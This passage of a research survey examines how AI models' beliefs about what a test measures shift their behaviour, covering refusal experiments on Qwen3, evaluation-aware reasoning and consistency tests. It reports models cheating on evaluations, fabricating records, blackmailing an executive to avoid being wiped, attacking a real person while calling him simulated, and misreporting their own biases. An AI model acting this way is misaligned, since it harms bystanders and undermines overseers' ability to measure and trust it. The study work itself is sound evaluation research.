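| "if I follow the guidelines" | Safety | 60.5% |
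| "me for alignment" | Safety | 61.0% |
| "me for safety" | Safety | 61.7% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | Safety | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | Safety | 70.7% |

The main result is that the refusal rate was 21.9 points higher with the ending "my ability to refuse" than with "my ability to follow complex instructions". The safety ending produced more refusals in 27 of the 30 pairings of a safety ending with an ability ending. All three exceptions involve "if I can generate such content", perhaps because "such content" points to what is wrong with the request.

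The headline pair probably exaggerates the effect of the model's guess about the purpose. One sentence mentions refusing and the other mentions following instructions, so each suggests an answer as well as a purpose. "Me for capabilities" and "me for safety" are a cleaner pair because they state little more than the purpose, and the difference between them is 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.5). The headline effect is also concentrated in some of the requests. It averages 2.5 points on the 26 of the 52 requests that contribute least to it.

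Every inserted sentence, including those about ability, raised the refusal rate above the 42.3% seen in the original 52 runs. The paper's prose and one of its captions get some of these effects backwards, describing the safety sentences as raising compliance. The experiment had no condition with a neutral inserted sentence, so it doesn't prove that thinking about an ability test makes Qwen3 more cautious than not thinking about tests at all. A sudden "Wait" may be enough to make the model reconsider. The experiment does show that Qwen3 refuses more after a sentence about a safety test than after most sentences about an ability test.

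How often the model repeated an inserted phrase poorly predicted the phrase's effect on refusals. In continuations that mentioned a test, the model repeated "my boundaries" 500 times, although that ending barely changed refusals compared with the generic ending. It repeated "ability to refuse" only 5 times in those continuations, but that ending had the largest effect.

Zhuang and Aranguri repeated the experiment on 50 requests with OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. The overall pattern was the same, including the exception for "generate such content". So the contrast isn't unique to Qwen3, though both models have 32 billion parameters and the experiments used the same kind of harmful request.

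### Taking the guess out

The reverse experiment was less successful. For 44 of the requests, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs in which Qwen3 had spontaneously written a sentence describing a test of ability or safety. They let the model continue from just before that sentence and from just after it. If the sentence itself determines whether the model refuses, refusal rates should differ between the two starting points.

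When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the sentence, Qwen3 wrote another of the same kind in about two-thirds of the continuations. Over half of these replacements came in the first new sentence. The other continuations are not a fair comparison group because they may have been different from the start, so Zhuang and Aranguri drew no causal conclusion. They contrast this with earlier work by Aranguri and Bloom on Kimi K2.5, where the sentence itself did seem to cause the change in compliance.

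Their counts do allow a simpler comparison, which avoids the selection problem by including every continuation, whether or not the framing came back:

| Framing in the original run | Refusals with the sentence kept | Refusals with the sentence cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Safety | 74.6% | 73.5% |

Cutting the sentence in which Qwen3 wrote what it thought the test was for made almost no difference. The gap between the framings was already nearly 30 points before that sentence, so something earlier in the request or the reasoning must have produced it. The cause could have been how harmful the request was, or an unstated guess about the test's purpose. The insertion experiment shows that a guess can change the decision, but the observed gap of 24 to 46 points doesn't measure the size of that effect.

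### Trap, safety test, puzzle or simulation

A model can also think that a situation has a purpose other than testing its ability or safety. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied what Gemini thinks is going on when it realises that a situation is not quite what it seems. They call this realisation "frame awareness", and it includes recognising a test as well as taking a situation for role-play or a simulation, which need not be a test.

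In each of the three test environments, Gemini could reach its goal by doing something wrong. One, ODCV-Bench, is a set of 40 office-like tasks. In one task, a clinic has to pass an audit that requires complete patient records, but some of the data is missing and the model can make it up. Another environment, Agentic Misalignment, casts the model as Alex, a company's AI system, which learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is also having an affair. Blackmailing Kyle is the only way for Alex to avoid being wiped.

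The prompt for the third environment, Secret Number, begins by stating what is being tested: "This problem measures your algorithmic reasoning ability". The model has at most 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower, but this answer is wrong 30% of the time. Identifying the number takes 10 bits of information, and each answer supplies at most about 0.12 bits, so an honest player will usually fail. The model can also explore the computer it is working on, where it can open the file containing the number or switch off the errors.

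The prompt identifies the task as a test, names the ability being measured, and instructs the model to respect the spirit of the task and not to "cheat or hack the evaluation". Gemini still often looked up the answer or got around the rules in some other way, though it cheated somewhat less when the prompt also allowed it to give up. Every run named the ability, so we can't tell from these results whether naming it made cheating more or less likely.

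An AI judge read Gemini's full reasoning and rated its frame awareness from 0 to 5, with 2 or more counting as clear awareness. Google DeepMind found that Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs with clear awareness as it did overall. For comparison, the team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the same environments, and both reliably declined to act unethically.

Gemini's average hides changes in opposite directions, depending on what it took the situation to be:

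| What Gemini took the situation to be | Example from its reasoning | Unethical actions compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trap set to make it break the rules | "This is a honeypot instruction" | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | "This strongly looks like a deceptive alignment / cheating evaluation" | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | "The 'solution' to this puzzle is undeniably blackmailing Kyle" | More |
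| A simulation or role-play | "I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation" | More |

Most of the runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly aware of being tested involved a safety test or a puzzle, so there is less evidence on traps and simulations.

In two runs of the blackmail scenario, Gemini identified the story as made up but interpreted similar evidence in opposite ways. In one run, it listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive as signs of a puzzle whose solution was blackmail. In the other, it reasoned that if this was a safety evaluation, the right response was to accept being shut down.

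Recognising a safety test didn't always prevent misconduct, and a model that suspects one can still misjudge what the tester wants. In one ODCV-Bench run, Gemini wrote "This is a classic AI ethics test", but went on to manipulate the data, calling it "an incredibly clever puzzle!" *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of models in chat and in control of simulated robots, includes a similar case. During a hazardous task, a model noted that refusing might be correct, then guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

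### Does the guess cause the action or excuse it?

Google DeepMind thinks it plausible that Gemini is unusually inclined to see contrived situations as puzzles, and that this partly explains its behaviour, but acknowledges that its results provide no direct causal evidence for this. A scenario that looks more like a puzzle may also make cheating more tempting for other reasons.

The judge's instructions could also have created some of the association. When Gemini considered several interpretations, the judge was to report "the one it effectively acted on". In a run like the one with the "clever puzzle", manipulated data would itself be a reason to choose "puzzle" over "safety test". For the separate ethics ratings, the judge was also instructed to excuse actions that were acceptable under a plausible reading of the task. This creates an opposite bias, since it should make runs that Gemini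 took for puzzles look less unethical. It's unclear which bias is larger.

Correlations of this kind can even have the wrong sign. Abdelnabi and Salem found that QwQ-32B carried out the harmful request behind 16.4% of the passages where it mentioned a test, compared with 38.8% of those where it treated the request as real. This suggests that awareness makes QwQ more cautious, but strengthening its awareness made it forge more documents. The two results come from different sets of requests, and Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful.

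Another possibility is motivated reasoning, where the model is already inclined towards the unethical action and calls the situation a puzzle to justify it. Google DeepMind finds this implausible because a model that blackmails someone fails the test regardless of its reasoning. To benefit from a false excuse, the model would have to foresee that researchers might read its reasoning and forgive the blackmail, and current models show little sign of planning that far ahead.

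But a model could reason in this biased way without trying to fool anyone, if training has strongly inclined it to finish tasks. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggests this. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, and stated that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, making up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit gave the model more evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved.

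The more edits Järviniemi and colleagues made, the more often Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked just as often, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every run. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Across all the models they tested, the researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If confusion alone explained these mistakes, some of them should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

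This seriously challenges the idea that behaviour simply follows from what the model thinks is going on, but it isn't decisive. A model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes while working, and asking whether a target is real is different from asking what a test measures. The findings on Qwen3 and Mythos 5 are also compatible, because a guess that researchers insert can change what a model does next, while a guess the model produces by itself can partly reflect what it was already going to do. Both effects may occur in Gemini.

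### Neither an upper nor a lower bound

Testers often assume that a model behaves at least as well when it recognises a test as it does in real use, which would make the rate of misconduct in a test a lower bound on the rate in real use. Some evidence is consistent with this assumption. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks.

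The assumption fails if a model sometimes mistakes a safety test for a puzzle, because the measured rate of misbehavior can then be too low or too high. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of comparable real tasks, in 5% of the test runs it thinks are safety tests, and in 50% of those it thinks are puzzles. If it thinks 80% of the runs are safety tests and the rest are puzzles, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, which is too low. If it thinks only 40% are safety tests, the measured rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%, which is too high. The tester sees only the measured rate and can't tell which way it is wrong. For this reason, Google DeepMind concludes that such tests often fail to give even a one-sided bound on misconduct in real use.

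Both kinds of error may occur within a single evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each one tried to carry out an attack on outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%. Newer Anthropic models attempted attacks in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also raised that possibility much more often, so their rates may be too low. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate may be too high. If the errors differ from model to model, the scores may not rank the models correctly.

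Researchers disagree about how to interpret misconduct by a model that takes its situation to be fake. Google DeepMind urges caution before calling such a model misaligned, since people also do things in games and plays that would be wrong elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the misconduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 called real people simulated. Their position seems stronger for models that will act outside a test, because if a model does harm only when it judges the target to be fake, its safety depends on how well it can tell real targets from fake ones. Google DeepMind partly concedes this, noting that a model inclined to see situations as puzzles might also do so in real use.

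Suppressing a model's test awareness is more informative when the model initially behaved well than when it misbehaved. If a model behaves perfectly in a test, Google DeepMind sees value in steering it away from test awareness, because any misconduct that then appears is worth reporting, even if it might be a side effect of the steering. If a model misbehaves while calling the test a puzzle, then behaves well after steering, the improvement is only weak evidence that it would behave well in real use. The steering may have changed something else, and a model that usually behaves well can still occasionally do harm.

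## What happens when the prompt names the trait being measured

A model that isn't told what a test measures can get it wrong, as Gemini did when it mistook an ethics test for a puzzle. A tester can prevent this by naming the trait in the prompt, but doing so can also change the model's answers. The score's usefulness then depends on how the answers changed.

### Request, reminder or cue to look good

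Suppose a model has to pick the better of two essays, one labeled with a famous author's name and the other with a student's. The researcher swaps the names in half of the runs, so the quality of the essays can't explain a preference for either name. The model picks the essay with the famous author's name 70% of the time. When the researcher adds "Be fair" to the prompt, the figure falls to 55%.

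The model may have treated "Be fair" as an instruction, like "Answer in French". If so, its score measures how fair it can be when told to, which may differ from how fair it is without the instruction.

The words may instead have worked as a reminder. Perhaps the model could already judge essays on their merits, but did not correct for the influence of the names until the prompt included the word "fair". In that case, the score measures how the model behaves after such a reminder.

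The words could also have prompted the model to try to look good. Knowing which quality was being tested, it may have given the answers it associates with a fair judge, for example by choosing the student more often regardless of the essays. The score would then be poor evidence of how it judges essays.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| How the name works | Predictions that set it apart |
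|---|---|
| Request | "Be fair" changes the answers more than "This measures your fairness", which asks for nothing. The model also obeys an unattractive request, such as "Favour famous authors". |
| Reminder | "Each essay carries its author's name" has much the same effect, although it doesn't mention fairness. It has little effect if the model had already brought up the names in its reasoning. |
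| Cue to look good | "This measures your favouritism" makes the model show less favouritism. The effect disappears if all the answers look equally good, or if the question is about someone else. |

Words like "consistent" and "ethical" raise the same problem as "fair". More than one explanation can be true, and few experiments have compared the explanations directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes.

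### Personality questionnaires

In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), language models rated 100 questionnaire statements from 1 to 5. The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally like to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low mood.

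The researchers varied how many questions the model saw at once, from 1 to 20, and began a new conversation for each batch so that it couldn't see earlier questions. GPT-4's scores moved towards the attractive end of every trait as the batches grew:

| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
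| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it. All eight models shifted in the same way, though by different amounts. From 1 to 10 questions per prompt, the change was 1.06 standard deviations in GPT-4, 0.98 in Llama 3, 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 in Llama 2.

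The number of questions probably matters because a personality test is easier to recognise from five statements about tidiness, parties and worry than from one about tidiness. When Salecha and colleagues showed models five questions and asked where the questions came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey over 90% of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted less, did so 55% and 45% of the time.

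The researchers then told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. With this label, a single question shifted GPT-4's answers about as much as a batch of five did without it, when the model was left to work out what the survey was.

The label seems to have acted more as a cue to look good than as a request. It doesn't specify any particular answer, and if GPT-4 had taken it as an instruction to display the traits on the questionnaire, neuroticism should have gone up with the others. But the label both announces a test and names its subject, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. It also names only personality in general, so GPT-4 still had to infer the trait from each statement.

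A model that agrees more readily in long batches could produce some of the same pattern. To check this, the researchers reworded the statements to describe the opposite of each trait, so that agreeing lowered the score. With every statement reversed, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations but was still in the attractive direction. With every statement worded positively, the shift was 1.15. If readiness to agree raises one shift as much as it lowers the other, averaging the two removes its effect and leaves a shift of about 0.85. This estimate is rough because negated statements may also be harder to interpret. Paraphrasing the questions and changing their order made little difference.

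Another possible explanation is that recognising a survey prompted GPT-4 to answer as a person would, but imitating an average person wouldn't fully explain its 20-question scores. Its answers to single questions averaged close to 3, the neutral midpoint, perhaps because it took an isolated question about its personality as one that doesn't apply to an AI. But its 20-question scores are more flattering on all five traits than the human averages that *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives for a similar questionnaire. The gap is largest for neuroticism, where people average 3.04 and GPT-4 scored 2.02.

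The same source gives scores for GPT-5, which are flattering on four traits but about average on extraversion. A flattering score alone is not evidence of bias, because a model may really be conscientious in its work. The earlier study's evidence of bias is that scores changed when only the batch size or the label changed. Its models date from 2022 to 2024, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

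### When both answers look equally good

If a model changes its answers to look good, the change should disappear when no answer looks better than another. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a questionnaire on this principle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each personality statement was, from 1 to 9. The researchers then paired statements about different traits, choosing 30 pairs whose ratings differed by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.18. For example, one statement might be about finishing work on time and the other about putting strangers at ease. The model indicated which statement was more accurate, and by how much, on a 7-point scale.

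Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 invented people whose Big Five profiles the researchers had set in advance. Each model answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. It also rated the same 60 statements one at a time. For each trait, the researchers took the change between the two instructions for every persona and divided the average change by its standard deviation:

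*d* = mean(good-impression score − honest score) / standard deviation of the differences

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive *d* always means a shift in the attractive direction.

Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons. All 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the attractive direction with ordinary ratings, but only 4 shifts were significant with matched pairs. Matched pairs yield half as many answers per questionnaire, so less precise measurement may explain some of this drop, but the shifts also became much smaller and were often close to zero.

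A questionnaire could also achieve this by making every persona look the same. Okada and colleagues checked for that by comparing the estimated profiles with the ones they had assigned. Estimates from the matched pairs were less accurate than those from ratings, but in most models their correlation with the assigned profiles was still at least 0.5.

The study instructed models to make a good impression, so it can't separate obedience from a tendency to look good. It does show that matching answers for attractiveness leaves little room for a general shift towards attractive ones, whatever causes it. Matching may offer less protection if the prompt names the trait. The sentence "This measures your conscientiousness" identifies which of two equally attractive statements counts, so a model can choose the one about finishing work on time. Testers who use matched pairs should still keep the trait's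 name out of the prompt.

### A notice that names no trait

A model can give a biased answer even when the prompt asks for an accurate one. *Value Leakage* examines cases where a model's own values influence its answers against the user's wishes. In its main experiment, the Donation Bet, the user asks for one of nine hard-to-check estimates, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes.

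The experiment works as follows:

1. The model answers each question many times with no mention of a bet. The median answer becomes the threshold.
2. The researchers add a note in which the user describes a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one.
3. In a second version, the good and bad causes change places.
4. The model gives 100 answers to each question in each version, or 1,800 in all.

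If the bet has no effect on a model's estimates, half of them should land on the good side, since the threshold is the model's own median. The bias *b* is the fraction of estimates that the bet sways. If those all land on the good side and the rest split evenly, the share on the good side is *p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)/2, so *b* = 2*p* − 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16.

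The prompt asks for the most accurate estimate both before and after the note about the bet. So the user had named accuracy as the goal, and most models still fell well short of it.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 could secure the good donation by estimating fewer than 40 million spots. As it reasoned, its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, it called the bet an attempt at manipulation and described 48 million as its honest answer.

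The researchers also told the model, in an evaluation note at the top of the prompt, that "This prompt is part of a model evaluation" and that its purpose was "to test your behavior". This test notice doesn't mention bias, honesty, accuracy or the bet, and "behavior" could refer to almost anything.

The notice still reduced the bias of almost every model tested, often greatly. In Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, the bias fell almost to zero. In Gemini 3.1 Pro it became negative, meaning the estimates were on the bad side more often than chance would predict. Orne had suspected that some human subjects overcorrect in this way when they realize what an experiment is testing.

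In a separate experiment on three Claude Opus models, the prompt named the problem without announcing a test. Adding "Don't give a biased answer." reduced the bias of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7. If the original bias came from not knowing what the user wanted, this explicit request should have helped Opus 4.7 at least as much as a vague notice did. However, the two results may come from different reasoning settings, and the request adds little to a prompt that already asks twice for accuracy.

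The explanation that the test notice acted as a reminder also seems incomplete. Even without the notice, most models had recognised the note about the bet as an attempt to influence them. They may still have missed the note's effect on their own estimates, as Opus 4.6 apparently did while it revised its number downwards.

The test notice may have worked by letting the models infer the trait. The bet is the only strange feature of the question, so a model that knows it is in a test can easily guess that the test is about resisting the bet. It would then have construct awareness even though nobody had named the construct. But the notice could also make a model more careful in general. A notice that named an unrelated trait, such as arithmetic, would help separate these explanations. If the original notice only makes the model more careful, the arithmetic notice should reduce the bias just as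 much.

The researchers argue that if models were biased because they had silently recognised a test, a notice telling them about the test should change nothing. The notice did have an effect, which makes silent recognition a less likely cause of the original bias but doesn't exclude it. A model could have suspected a test without being sure, or thought at first that the test was about helping a good cause.

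The effect is large, whereas in Jonnalagadda's experiments the sentence "this is an evaluation" had no detectable effect on refusals by itself. One possible reason is that companies train their models extensively on when to refuse, but much less on how to estimate the number of spots on giraffes. Models may also find it easier to guess the purpose of the Donation Bet.

Asking for an unbiased answer did not consistently make the Opus models more candid about the bias that remained, and neither did either of two longer system prompts. The system prompts, one of which Anthropic uses for its own chat service, did more than halve the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

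### Asking for fairness and removing temptation

Another experiment in *Value Leakage* resembles the two-essay example. The researchers gave coding agents a spreadsheet of questions, each with four answers, and asked them to choose the best answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but labels in the spreadsheet randomly attributed them to two larger and two smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

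Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, both favoured answers labelled with the names of the larger models. They also showed some preference for their own companies' models. On a set of mathematical proofs, for example, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the test on everyday chat questions with a request for fairness. The request removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Its wording makes the result harder to interpret, because it told the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". Claude Code may have responded by leaving out the column of model names, which would stop it from favouring a name even if its judgement was as biased as before.

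A stricter version, which told the agents to load only the questions and answers, removed the bias in both agents without mentioning fairness. This is the better instruction for a user who wants fair grades, but both versions prevent a researcher from measuring how fairly a model grades when it can see the names.

The same paper has a clearer case of models failing to carry out a request. In one prompt, friends who can't agree on a weekend activity ask the model to choose between two options at random, adding, "Don't factor in any preferences, just random." The researchers had separately asked each model to score 100 activities by how much it preferred them. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model chose it was 0.82. Random choices would give a correlation near zero.

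GPT-5.5 also had a correlation of 0.53 when it could look up the current time to the microsecond, an easy source of random digits. It often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Every prompt in this experiment told the model to ignore its preferences, so we don't know how biased the choices would have been without that instruction. But the results show that a model can be explicitly told to ignore its preferences, present its answer as having done so, and still be strongly biased. Ability may be part of the problem, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting but did at lower ones. A test that names the trait in its instructions can therefore measure how much effort the model puts into following them, as well as the trait itself.

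### Describing oneself and describing others

A tendency to look good should also weaken when the question is about someone else. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models or model settings from six companies to predict how often they would do things like give up a correct answer under pressure, lie or misuse a tool. It also asked them the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and compared both sets of predictions with how the models behaved in nine evaluations.

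In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.19). For example, a model that expected AI agents in general to misbehave in 40% of cases would typically predict 25% for itself. When models could see the exact test questions, the difference was 0.09.

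Asking about the model itself raised the predictions on tests of ability, where a high score is good, so the models weren't just giving lower numbers for themselves. It had no effect on a measure of discrimination where neither direction is clearly better. A cue to look good would produce this pattern. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs to be repeated with new data.

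A model could honestly expect to behave better than the average agent, and some models do. But the self-reports understated the harmful behaviour the researchers measured, and most of this understatement went away when the question was about AI agents in general. The self-reports were also no better than answers to the general question at identifying the situations in which a model would misbehave. Their correlation with the model's actual behaviour across situations was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the general question.

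Other results make it less clear that the models are trying to protect an image. On one benchmark of dangerous behaviour, models consistently answered first-person questions with denials, whichever model the questions named. The researchers also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say only how many statements on a list apply to them. People often admit more this way because nobody can tell which statements they meant. The method made no detectable difference where the models' direct self-reports failed. Perhaps models have simply learned to describe themselves as well-behaved, whether or not an admission could be traced to them.

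Models can also avoid describing other people unflatteringly. In an experiment reported in *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences, such as a preference for routine, which indicates low openness. It correctly identified every high trait, but only 0% to 40% of the low ones, depending on the trait. The researchers attribute this to social desirability bias from training on human feedback. A comparison meant to remove such bias should therefore avoid questions about the user as well as the model.

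None of these studies compared prompts that name a trait with prompts that don't. They show that models shift towards flattering answers in circumstances where a cue to look good should work, but not how much of that shift an instruction naming the trait would cause.

### Rewarding caution or confidence

Naming a desirable quality can change the kind of mistakes a model makes while barely changing how many. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on problems such as converting numbers between bases and working out the day of the week for a date. One version of the prompt praised caution and rewarded expressing uncertainty, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. The model solved 24 problems in each version at each of two reasoning settings.

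At the medium setting, accuracy was 62.5% whether the prompt praised caution or competence. At the high setting, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for competence, a difference of three problems. The model gave 4 confident wrong answers when the prompt praised caution and 8 when it praised competence. It expressed uncertainty in 12.5% to 16.7% of cases with the caution prompt and in 4.2% with the competence prompt.

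With so few problems, differences of this size could easily be chance. The count of confident errors is also questionable because the scoring program may have picked up some of the doubts from the model's hidden reasoning, which a user would never see. Every answer in the caution version met the requirement to give only the answer, which leaves little room to express doubt.

The wording also told the model how to behave, so following instructions is enough to explain why it expressed more doubt in one version and less in the other, without assuming it was trying to appear careful or competent. The caution version led to about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning, which may have helped with the harder calculations. If the shift in errors is real, a tester who scored only accuracy at the medium setting would have seen identical results for both versions and concluded that the wording didn't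 matter.

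## Two worked cases: naming consistency and naming ethics

Naming the trait distorts a consistency test and an ethics test in different ways. A consistency score measures how well a model's answers agree with one another, so a model can raise it by repeating itself, even if the answers are poor. An ethics score often depends on whether the model notices a moral issue, and the word "ethics" in the prompt cues it to look for one. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

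### Repeating an answer

Take the nurse who signed for checks she never made. A tester wants to know whether a model applies the same standard every time, so she asks it to decide the case twice, with different wording the second time. Suppose it chooses option A, reporting the nurse, with probability *p*. If the two answers are independent, they agree when both are A or both are B:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

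At *p* = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

Now suppose the tester asks both questions in one conversation and begins with "This measures your consistency." The model can see its first answer and repeat it. If it always does so, agreement rises to 100%, but the model still chooses A in 80% of conversations, because nothing has made its first answer more stable. It would report four of five nurses who did the same thing and only warn the fifth. The tester wanted to know whether the model treats like cases alike, but the model can get a perfect score without doing so.

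A model can also copy its first answer only some of the time. If it copies with probability *c* and otherwise decides again from scratch, agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 68%, which is 84% when it copies half the time.

A value of 0.8 is realistic for some models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about healthcare decisions ten times each, with answers on five- or seven-option scales. The median share of runs that gave a model's most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Other models vary much less. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 over ten runs on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. An instruction to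 be consistent could make GPT-5.4-mini look much better, but it could hardly raise the other two models' scores.

### Earlier answers matter even when nobody mentions consistency

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. Armstrong used pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, and measured the change in the second. The prompt contained no instruction to keep the answers consistent.

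In 21 of the 22 open-weight models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the remaining model, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points. Two answers from the same conversation are therefore not independent, even without a naming instruction, so 68% is the wrong baseline for them.

The direction of the change also varied with the model's role. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when its system prompt described a helpful assistant. A tester who adds "be consistent" and rewrites the role at the same time could mistake the effect of the role for the effect of the instruction. A first "Yes" can also make a second less likely without the model being inconsistent, since someone who calls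 chess a sport may reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby.

### What separate conversations fix

If the tester asks the second question in a new conversation, the model can't copy its first answer. But the instruction is still in both conversations and can change how the model decides. A model trying to match an answer it can't see might choose whichever answer seems most standard. If this raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.95, agreement rises to 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%.

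| Situation | Chooses A | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, no instruction | 80% | 68% |
| Same conversation, second answer always copied | 80% | 100% |
| Same conversation, second answer copied half the time | 80% | 84% |
| Separate conversations, instruction shifts the choice | 95% | 90.5% |

Agreement alone can also miss a large change. If an instruction moved the model from choosing A 80% of the time to choosing B 80% of the time, agreement would stay at 68% even though most of its decisions had reversed. The tester should therefore report how often the model picks each option, separately for each dilemma. An average over many dilemmas can hide the shift. If the model favours A in half of them and B in the other half, the overall share of A stays at 50% however predictable the model becomes.

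Running all four combinations (with or without the instruction, in the same or separate conversations) separates the two effects. Suppose agreement without the instruction is 68% in separate conversations and 75% in the same one, and the instruction raises these to 72% and 95%. The instruction adds 4 points when the model can't see its earlier answer and 20 when it can, so 16 of those 20 points depend on seeing that answer. Control sentences, which a later section covers, can show whether the other 4 come from the word "consistent" or from adding any sentence at all.

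Some consistency tests work better in one conversation than in separate ones. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model stands by a correct answer under pressure. It uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, then challenges the model with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The earlier answer has to be visible in the conversation, and repeating it is correct. Telling the model that the test measures consistency would still spoil the test, because it would reveal that the model should hold firm whatever the challenge.

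Restricting the test to correct answers also avoids rewarding a model for sticking to a mistake. That restriction is rarely possible with moral questions, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that a model can become much more consistent with little improvement in judgement. Training a model on its own moral arguments reduced the share of verdicts that flipped when the options were swapped, from 14.3% to 6.6%. Its rate of moral sycophancy, which means siding with whichever party to a conflict is telling the story, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

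Adding example answers to the untrained model's prompt worked even better. Arbitrary examples cut flips to 4.3% but left sycophancy at 48.8%, while four carefully chosen ones cut flips to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%. A tester who measured only flips would have seen little difference between the two sets.

### A consistency test that doesn't announce itself

A researcher can also test for consistency without mentioning it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people argue for a position and then tend to move towards it. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write an essay favourable to Vladimir Putin, critical of him, or about a topic in statistics. In the same conversation, they then introduced an "unrelated task" and asked four questions about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia. The prompt told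 GPT-4o to base its answers on its broad knowledge, not on the essay.

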